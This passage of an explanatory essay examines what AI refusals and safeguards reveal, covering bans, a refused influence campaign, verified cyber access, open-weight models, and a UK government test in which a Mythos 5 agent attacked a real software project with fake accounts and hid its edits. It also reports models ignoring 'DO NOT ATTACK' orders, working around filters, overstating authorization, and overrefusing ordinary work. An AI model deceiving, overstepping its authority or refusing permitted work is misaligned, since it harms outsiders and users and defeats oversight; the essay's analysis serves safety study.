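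Bans often come after a good deal of harm. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. It used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products recognized it, and it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals stole a victim's AI access keys, which let software use a model on the victim's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Checking the account owner's identity would not have stopped them.

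Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt at distillation. Strong filters could explain this, but so could limited access, since Fable 5 was available for little more than two of the nine months and Mythos only to selected users. The company also cannot count attackers it never detected. The reports show that bans and monitoring stop some serious misuse, but they do not show what share.

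### A refused campaign that went ahead

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case that shows what can happen after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's six-part outline included posting negative comments about her, accusing her of far-right leanings and sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents.

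ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending messages. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six parts of the outline and left out Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators searched for the campaign online and found that a hashtag from the status report had appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone saw the posts. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media companies took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI banned the user.

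The refusal kept ChatGPT from writing the plan but did not stop the campaign. This looks like displacement, in which someone blocked by one safeguard turns to another tool. The user's other reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The operators may have used one of these models to plan the Takaichi campaign, but OpenAI did not establish that. The operators already had an outline and plenty of staff, so they may not have needed AI to plan it.

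The campaign's small audience is not good evidence that the refusal weakened it either. Its accounts had little reach, and OpenAI concluded from the operations it studied that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

OpenAI learned of the campaign's launch only because the user returned. ChatGPT had refused to plan the operation, but the user also used it to edit reports on similar ones, and those requests gave investigators much of their evidence. If ChatGPT had refused those too, the user might have left sooner and OpenAI would have known less. Someone who heard only about the refusal could easily have false confidence that ChatGPT had prevented an attack on a prime minister.

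### Security workers who must prove who they are

Companies can also limit who gets to use a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Most people had no access to Mythos 5, so they could never see it refuse a request.

For security professionals, by contrast, safeguards can be very obvious, because their work often requires finding a flaw and proving that someone could exploit it, as an attacker does. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer looser safeguards to people who prove their identity and explain their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels in late 2026.

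| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

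Individuals must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic uses a contractor called Persona for both checks. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and they may still get refusals for work that their level allows.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is similar. Individuals go through a government ID check and further identity screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI warns that approval does not remove all refusals. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described losing access when a paid plan lapsed, subscribing again, and then getting stuck on a page that asked them to retry the identity check.

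Some people refuse to apply for special access. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in techtipsy's own product. It found a simple one, but a safeguard interrupted the fix. Anthropic's guidance allows people to patch known issues without special access, so the interruption was probably a mistake by the company's own rules. The developer objected to handing over an ID and turned to GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. GLM confirmed the flaw, then helped fix it and check the repair.

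This is clearer evidence of displacement than the Takaichi case, because the developer named the replacement and described what it did. But here the safeguard displaced someone doing legitimate work. In the post, the developer dismisses the safeguards, accuses Anthropic of making the world less safe, and suggests that the company may want regulators to keep out its competitors. The experience did not make the developer think AI was under control, though one angry post can't represent a profession.

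The developer also argued that criminals don't need anyone's approval, since they can use models without safeguards. That is true of some criminals, but Anthropic's September report describes suspected spies and professional criminals who used Claude even though they risked exposure and a ban. They presumably found it better or more convenient than the alternatives. Criminals who prefer other models would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the report cannot show which choice is more common.

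### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures work only while the company controls access to the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then cannot check who is using the model, monitor conversations, ban accounts, or keep its filters and refusals in place. Firms that rent out access to open-weight models can add safeguards, but a determined user can choose another firm or run the model privately.

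The developer can withhold the weights or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but only before release. Companies with closed models can also make those models' abilities harder to copy. Anthropic's filters look for distillation partly because the company fears that others could use Claude's answers to build a model almost as capable as Fable 5 and release it without safeguards.

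How much an attacker loses by switching from a well-guarded chatbot to a weaker open-weight model depends on the task. An attacker who only wants propaganda loses little, but one who needs the strongest available hacking ability may lose a great deal, at least until an open-weight model offers the same ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers ask a well-guarded chatbot for help and its safeguards stop 95 of them. If 60 of those 95 turn to an open-weight model and half of the 60 get what they need, 35 of the original 100 succeed. The safeguards stop 95% of the attackers at the chatbot but prevent only 65% from getting help at all.

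## When an AI agent calls an act harmful and does it anyway

Filters, bans and identity checks guard against people who want to misuse a model. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, can cause harm that nobody requested. In July 2026 an agent built on Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test. Mythos 5 is the less restricted version of Fable 5, which had refused to answer a question about mitochondria a few weeks earlier.

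### What happened in the July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests, among other things, how much new models could help with cyberattacks. In this test, agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5. They gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

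In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organizations, by AISI's count. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

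Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was looking for a way to finish its task. AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed to the behavior. Faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge seem unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits, and no instruction ruled out manipulating people. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

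iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's written reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosts the project. The agent therefore didn't take the whole internet for a simulation, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had already examined other incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, where it found two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

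### Would it have stopped if it had known?

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developers were not authorized targets of the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the agent's actions, so the replay put nobody at risk.

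From each version of the summary, the researchers either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior stayed the same, and even with all 16 clarifications, it prepared or completed a further step of the attack in all 25 attempts.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize those three, since an agent should never ignore a direct prohibition. The drop from 25 to three also shows that an order changed the model's behavior far more than facts about harm did. With so few attempts, the true rate of ignoring the order could be from about 3% to 31%.

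Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, when the year really was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack proceeded. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

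This kind of reasoning can also defeat a safeguard that users never see. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. However, the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all versions of Claude.

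### Attack rates in newer models

To see whether the July incident was a fluke, the researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. In each challenge, the agent had an authorized target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

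| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
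| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models that scored 0%, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might attack often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

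The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the runs that the researchers checked for it. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better training explains the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

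The test may instead overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack if it believed that real people were involved. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The attacks were outside its task whether or not real people were involved.

### Why refusal suits answers better than actions

A chatbot that refuses to write instructions for a weapon prevents any harm its text would have done, though the user may find instructions elsewhere. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers have wrongly applied this refusal method to agents, because the harm in an agent's action often comes from using more authority than the user granted.

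Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent does it with a tool that can change everything in the account. The request was innocent, so there was nothing to refuse, but the agent used power that nobody gave it. A test that records only whether a model refuses or complies would score this agent the same as one that touched only the folder. Li and Zhao therefore want developers to measure separately whether the agent did the task, stayed within its authority, and resisted instructions planted by outsiders.

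Li and Zhao cite research in which refusal training backfired. Developers had trained a model to reject planted instructions. It then encountered a planted instruction to delete a user's account, phrased as a routine quality check. The original model refused, but the trained one obeyed because the request contained none of the words it had learned to treat as dangerous. The trained model obeyed in 78% of such attacks. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Models without the training had a different weakness. They used only the authority they needed, from start to finish, in under 15% of requests. Because Li and Zhao chose these results to support a position, the results show that refusal training can make an agent less safe, but not that it usually does.

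The July incident fits their main point well. Mythos 5 had a legitimate assignment, which even a model that refused every harmful request would have accepted. Many steps later, the agent carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-6 Astra's conduct shows how unclear an agent's authority can become. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often asked for permission to attack an outsider. It always got the same automated reply, to proceed using its "best judgement", and sometimes treated that as approval.

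Li and Zhao go too far when they argue that training cannot make agents respect limits because those limits are missing from what the model reads. In the replay, the summary stated the limits, and Mythos 5 could report them correctly when asked but did not follow them. Several newer models cited the limits when they held back, which suggests that training may help, unless they held back only because they suspected a test. Li and Zhao's argument better supports their remedy, a separate program that checks each action against the user's permission and blocks anything beyond it.

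### The objection that the safeguards were off

AISI's test differed from what the public uses because the testers had removed the cyber filters that Anthropic puts around Fable 5. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. Even without the filters, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. People who trust Fable 5 not to attack strangers during an ordinary task, such as sorting a spreadsheet, are probably right.

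But if that objection is right, the public's protection comes largely from filters and limits on access, and companies relax both for some users. Approved security teams get looser filters, and a developer's staff may use models that nobody outside the company can. Anthropic also caught rare cases in its internal use of Mythos 5.1 where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation, so an agent can mistake real work for an exercise even when it isn't being tested.

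AISI also ran both the original test and the replays without the cyber filters, so its results do not show how much the filters would have stopped. A filter that scans for malicious code might well have caught the submission, but it would be less likely to flag an agent opening a second account and politely urging someone to accept a change.

### What chat refusals reveal about an agent

The answer depends first on what produced the refusal. A filter probably stopped the question about mitochondria, so the user learned that Anthropic had a strict biology filter, but nothing about what Fable 5 would do on its own. If the same filter screens the model's work as an agent, the refusal is some evidence of protection there, but only on the subjects the filter covers.

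A refusal that comes from the model's own training is a little more informative, because it suggests that the model can recognize a harmful request. The replay is the closest available test of how far that recognition carries over to actions, although the researchers asked models about harm rather than asking them for help with an attack. Most of the models consistently answered that attacking would harm a real person. Some of them then attacked and Opus 5.5 did not, so nobody could have told from the answers alone which models would attack. As an invented example, if 99% of careful agents and 95% of reckless ones give the right answer, hearing it would raise the probability that an agent is careful from 50% to only 51%.

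Experts with much better evidence than chat refusals have also had trouble predicting what agents will do. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The company also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to planted instructions. In AISI's later challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Opus 4.8's shorter runs may explain part of the difference, but resisting other people's instructions is also a separate skill from restraining one's own plans.

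Long tasks weaken the inference further, because an agent has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question. If an agent oversteps in one action out of 1,000, and each action is independent, it has an 18% chance of overstepping at least once in 200 actions. A user could easily see 100 sensible chat answers from the same model without encountering a fault that rare.

Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their email would therefore learn more from its permissions than from its refusals. An agent that can only draft messages cannot send a harmful one, whether or not it believes the people involved are real.

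## What companies tell officials about refusals

A user deciding whether to trust an agent can check its permissions, but can't inspect a company's safeguards against serious misuse. Officials can learn more by questioning companies at hearings, reading the long reports that developers publish about new models and, in some places, demanding evidence by law. Their mistakes also matter more, because they decide what companies have to prove.

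### How companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and worked from the top 25 results. Half of the documents were announcements, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a way of reading closely for how language creates and justifies power.

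Researchers found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies welcomed regulation in general but asked for it to be light. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, two industries known for strict inspection.

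De and colleagues did not identify refusals as a theme in the companies' documents. The companies pointed mainly to testing, monitoring and expert committees, so if the documents reassure officials, refusals are probably not the main reason. Many of the documents are not reassuring, because they warn of biological weapons and of AI systems that deceive their designers. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

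De and colleagues think such admissions give companies room to fail. The admissions could equally be honest warnings, and close reading cannot show which they are, since a company that claimed certainty would also deserve criticism. Some of the material was also old. One document describes GPT-4, released in 2023, as OpenAI's latest model. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how readers respond.

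Maeda and Buening (2026) make a stronger accusation in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, which concerns chatbots designed to seem human. They argue that companies treat emotional harm to users as a malfunction or a user's mistake, when it comes from features that keep people talking. They also argue that giving a chatbot a kind, well-behaved personality as a safety measure can deepen the attachment that causes the harm. Schneier applied the term "safety theater" to airport guards who did little good, but Maeda and Buening apply it to measures that may do harm and also shift responsibility to users. Their argument concerns emotional dependence and doesn't carry over easily to refusals about weapons, which give users little reason to keep talking.

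### Refusal rates in a system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports that the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests and handled 99.5% of harmful ones safely.

OpenAI publishes a similar pair of measures on its evaluations hub. The first, "not_unsafe", checks that an answer contains nothing OpenAI's policies count as unsafe. The second, "not_overrefuse", checks that the model complied with a harmless request. A program scores both. A model can pass the first check with a partial answer, so a high "not_unsafe" score doesn't show how often users see a refusal.

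Publishing both figures is good practice, because a company cannot score well on both just by making its model refuse more often. But the figures leave out much that an official would need to know.

When companies tell officials about refusals, they may omit the filters around the model. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. Yet the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of tasks. These results don't conflict, because Anthropic was describing the model's behavior on other subjects, while the outside testers also encountered its filters. An official who read only the sentence about over-refusal would have had little reason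 to expect that biologists' questions would be refused so often.

A single percentage also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. If a model handles 995 of 1,000 harmful requests safely, the other five answers might contain insults or instructions for a nerve agent. The percentage also doesn't show what happens when somebody keeps trying. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests", which means the model usually gave a safe response to a single message. GAO's investigators sent more than one message and got attack plans from four chatbots.

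Some safety improvements apply only to one product. The Fable 5 card disclosed that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updated instructions on claude.ai had largely fixed such problems. Another company that builds an app on the same model does not automatically get those instructions.

System cards contain better evidence than refusal rates. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use and from people trying to defeat its safeguards, and reported that the model responded more safely than its predecessor. Anthropic stated in the Fable 5.1 card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass. The more thoroughly testers searched for one, the more that finding should reassure officials.

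OpenAI has made a similar point about its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and wrote in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is right, but an official who reads only a summary of the results may never see it.

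Officials who are told that a model "refuses" requests can overestimate how much they have learned. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that telling a regulator a system "sees" or "recognizes" something doesn't explain what the system should do or how it could fail. A purchasing rule for a system that identifies apples would be more useful if it specified the image conditions and the acceptable error rate. Similarly, "the model refuses dangerous requests" is useful only if the company also says which requests it refuses, from what kind of attacker, and how often it fails.

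### Safety scores that mostly track ability

Even an accurate score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. For example, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A larger model tends to score higher because it has learned more facts, so its developer can announce that the model is more truthful without having done any work on safety.

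To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using a standard statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

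| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting bypasses written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting bypasses refined by another AI model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
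| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied were closely tied to general ability. They say Google DeepMind reported one of these, a bias test, as a measure of safety, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies sometimes present such tests as safety measures for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.

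Safetywashing doesn't describe most refusal scores well, however. Companies could not raise a model's resistance to bypasses just by making it more capable. More capable models did slightly worse, though with so few models the true relationship could be close to zero. The table also shows why a safety score can rise without risk falling. As models improved, they learned more that could help someone build a weapon, so the same safeguards had more to block.

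Ren and colleagues did not test how often models refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Refusal rates on those requests have a different weakness, because a company can raise them by making a model more cautious about all requests. Officials who see only these rates can't tell whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or simply refuses too much.

### Safety work that adds confidence but little knowledge

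Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, named a problem they had seen in both accidents and everyday safety work. Probative blindness occurs when a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them good reason to be. Safety engineers were already discussing the idea. In a mailing-list message titled *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, Bishop (2014) described it as "people ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence" and suggested that it might apply to that fire.

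In September 2006, for example, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had recently paid the manufacturer for a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the document left 40% of the identified risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

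Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, said that safety cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". The ministry had more documents than before but understood the aircraft no better. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry had also accepted the manufacturer's work with little review or challenge. The engineers who maintained the Nimrods did not help write the safety case, and few knew it existed.

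A refusal test could mislead officials in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of crude requests is passed by 98% of models with strong protection against skilled attackers and 90% of models with weak protection. An official who initially thought strong and weak protection equally likely should be 52% sure that a model has strong protection after it passes. If a thick report and a confident briefing leave the official 80% sure, the test justifies only two of the 30 percentage points of added confidence.

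The comparison with the Nimrod has limits. AI companies publish their system cards, and outsiders can test the models and contradict the companies' claims, as Vals AI did. Haddon-Cave also thought safety cases were invaluable when people used them to look for danger, and he wanted to rename them "risk cases" to encourage this.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most advanced AI tend to call a model safe because its developer could not find problems just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. In a document that De and colleagues quote, Anthropic drew its own comparison with the flight tests that prove an aircraft airworthy.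 Feakins and colleagues would count those tests as only one step. They want evidence from the whole life of a model, beginning with choices about its training data.

Safety cases also tend to make yes-or-no claims, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that decision-makers still have to ask how likely such a claim is to be true, and recommends expressing this as a probability. It applies this idea to the "inability" argument that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. Anthropic could not honestly make that argument about Fable 5 and biological weapons, because it believed the model could give significant help. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards, so officials now have more reason to ask how well those work.

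### What Europe and California require

The European Union and California both have rules on the evidence that developers of the most advanced models should provide. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Binding |
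| Evidence about safeguards | Tests of how well they work, including against attempts to get around them | A published safety policy, and summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Outside testers | Expected, with some exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them |
| Who receives the evidence | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, with some redactions |
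| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

(The first four California entries describe the duties of large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.)

Neither sets a minimum refusal rate. The EU code lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one possible safeguard, but it calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them. A signatory whose only evidence was a 99.5% score on plainly worded requests would therefore fall short. The code's main weakness is that companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, and try to show compliance with the AI Act another way.

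California law gives developers more freedom to choose their evidence. A large developer must explain how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law doesn't require any particular test. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify whether publishing an accurate refusal rate without the results of bypass attempts would be misleading.

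Under either set of rules, someone still has to question what the company submits. The Ministry of Defence formally required a safety case and received one. A government office without the staff to challenge a model report could end up in the same position.

### How officials have treated refusals

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely used model of similar ability. He also testified, as De and colleagues note, that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks". But at the same hearing he urged Congress to regulate AI and suggested that the government license the most powerful models.

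Some officials have accepted refusals as a sign of better safeguards. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about its model LLaMA, which had leaked online. They complained that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, whereas ChatGPT refused on ethical grounds. One refused request is weak evidence, although the senators were probably right that ChatGPT had the stronger safeguards. They still did not become complacent about OpenAI, and that September they proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a license from an independent oversight body.

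Other officials have said explicitly that safeguards can't be relied on. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported in May 2024 that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass their safeguards. In the United States, GAO told policymakers in a 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to misuse, even with safeguards. It described attackers who lead a chatbot to a harmful answer in small steps or use a second AI system to reword a request until it works. GAO also warned that developers have more incentive to improve performance than security.

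In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 soon after the Amazon bypass. This is the best test so far of what officials do when refusals conflict with other evidence. If the model's frequent refusals had convinced officials that Anthropic had it under control, they would have had less reason to act. They seem to have given more weight to the bypass, although one dramatic episode may not be typical of how governments judge AI.

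Public statements are also a biased sample of what officials believe. Officials who write reports on AI misuse or question Altman at a hearing know more about the subject than most of their colleagues. A legislator who had seen a chatbot refuse a few alarming requests and decided that the problem was solved would probably say nothing and not support a bill, so false confidence would show up mainly as inaction.

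Officials may also have other reasons for not acting. In the documents that De and colleagues studied, companies argue for lighter rules by saying that heavy ones would slow innovation or assign blame unfairly. An official persuaded by those arguments might oppose a testing requirement even if they had little faith in refusals. In polls, most Americans say they have little or no confidence in AI companies, so officials have little excuse to be complacent.

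No known study has measured what officials infer from refusals. De and colleagues recommend surveys and experiments on how audiences react to what companies write about safety. Researchers could start with legislative staff, showing some of them only a model's refusal rates and others the results of bypass tests as well, then asking both groups whether they would still require an outside test before release.
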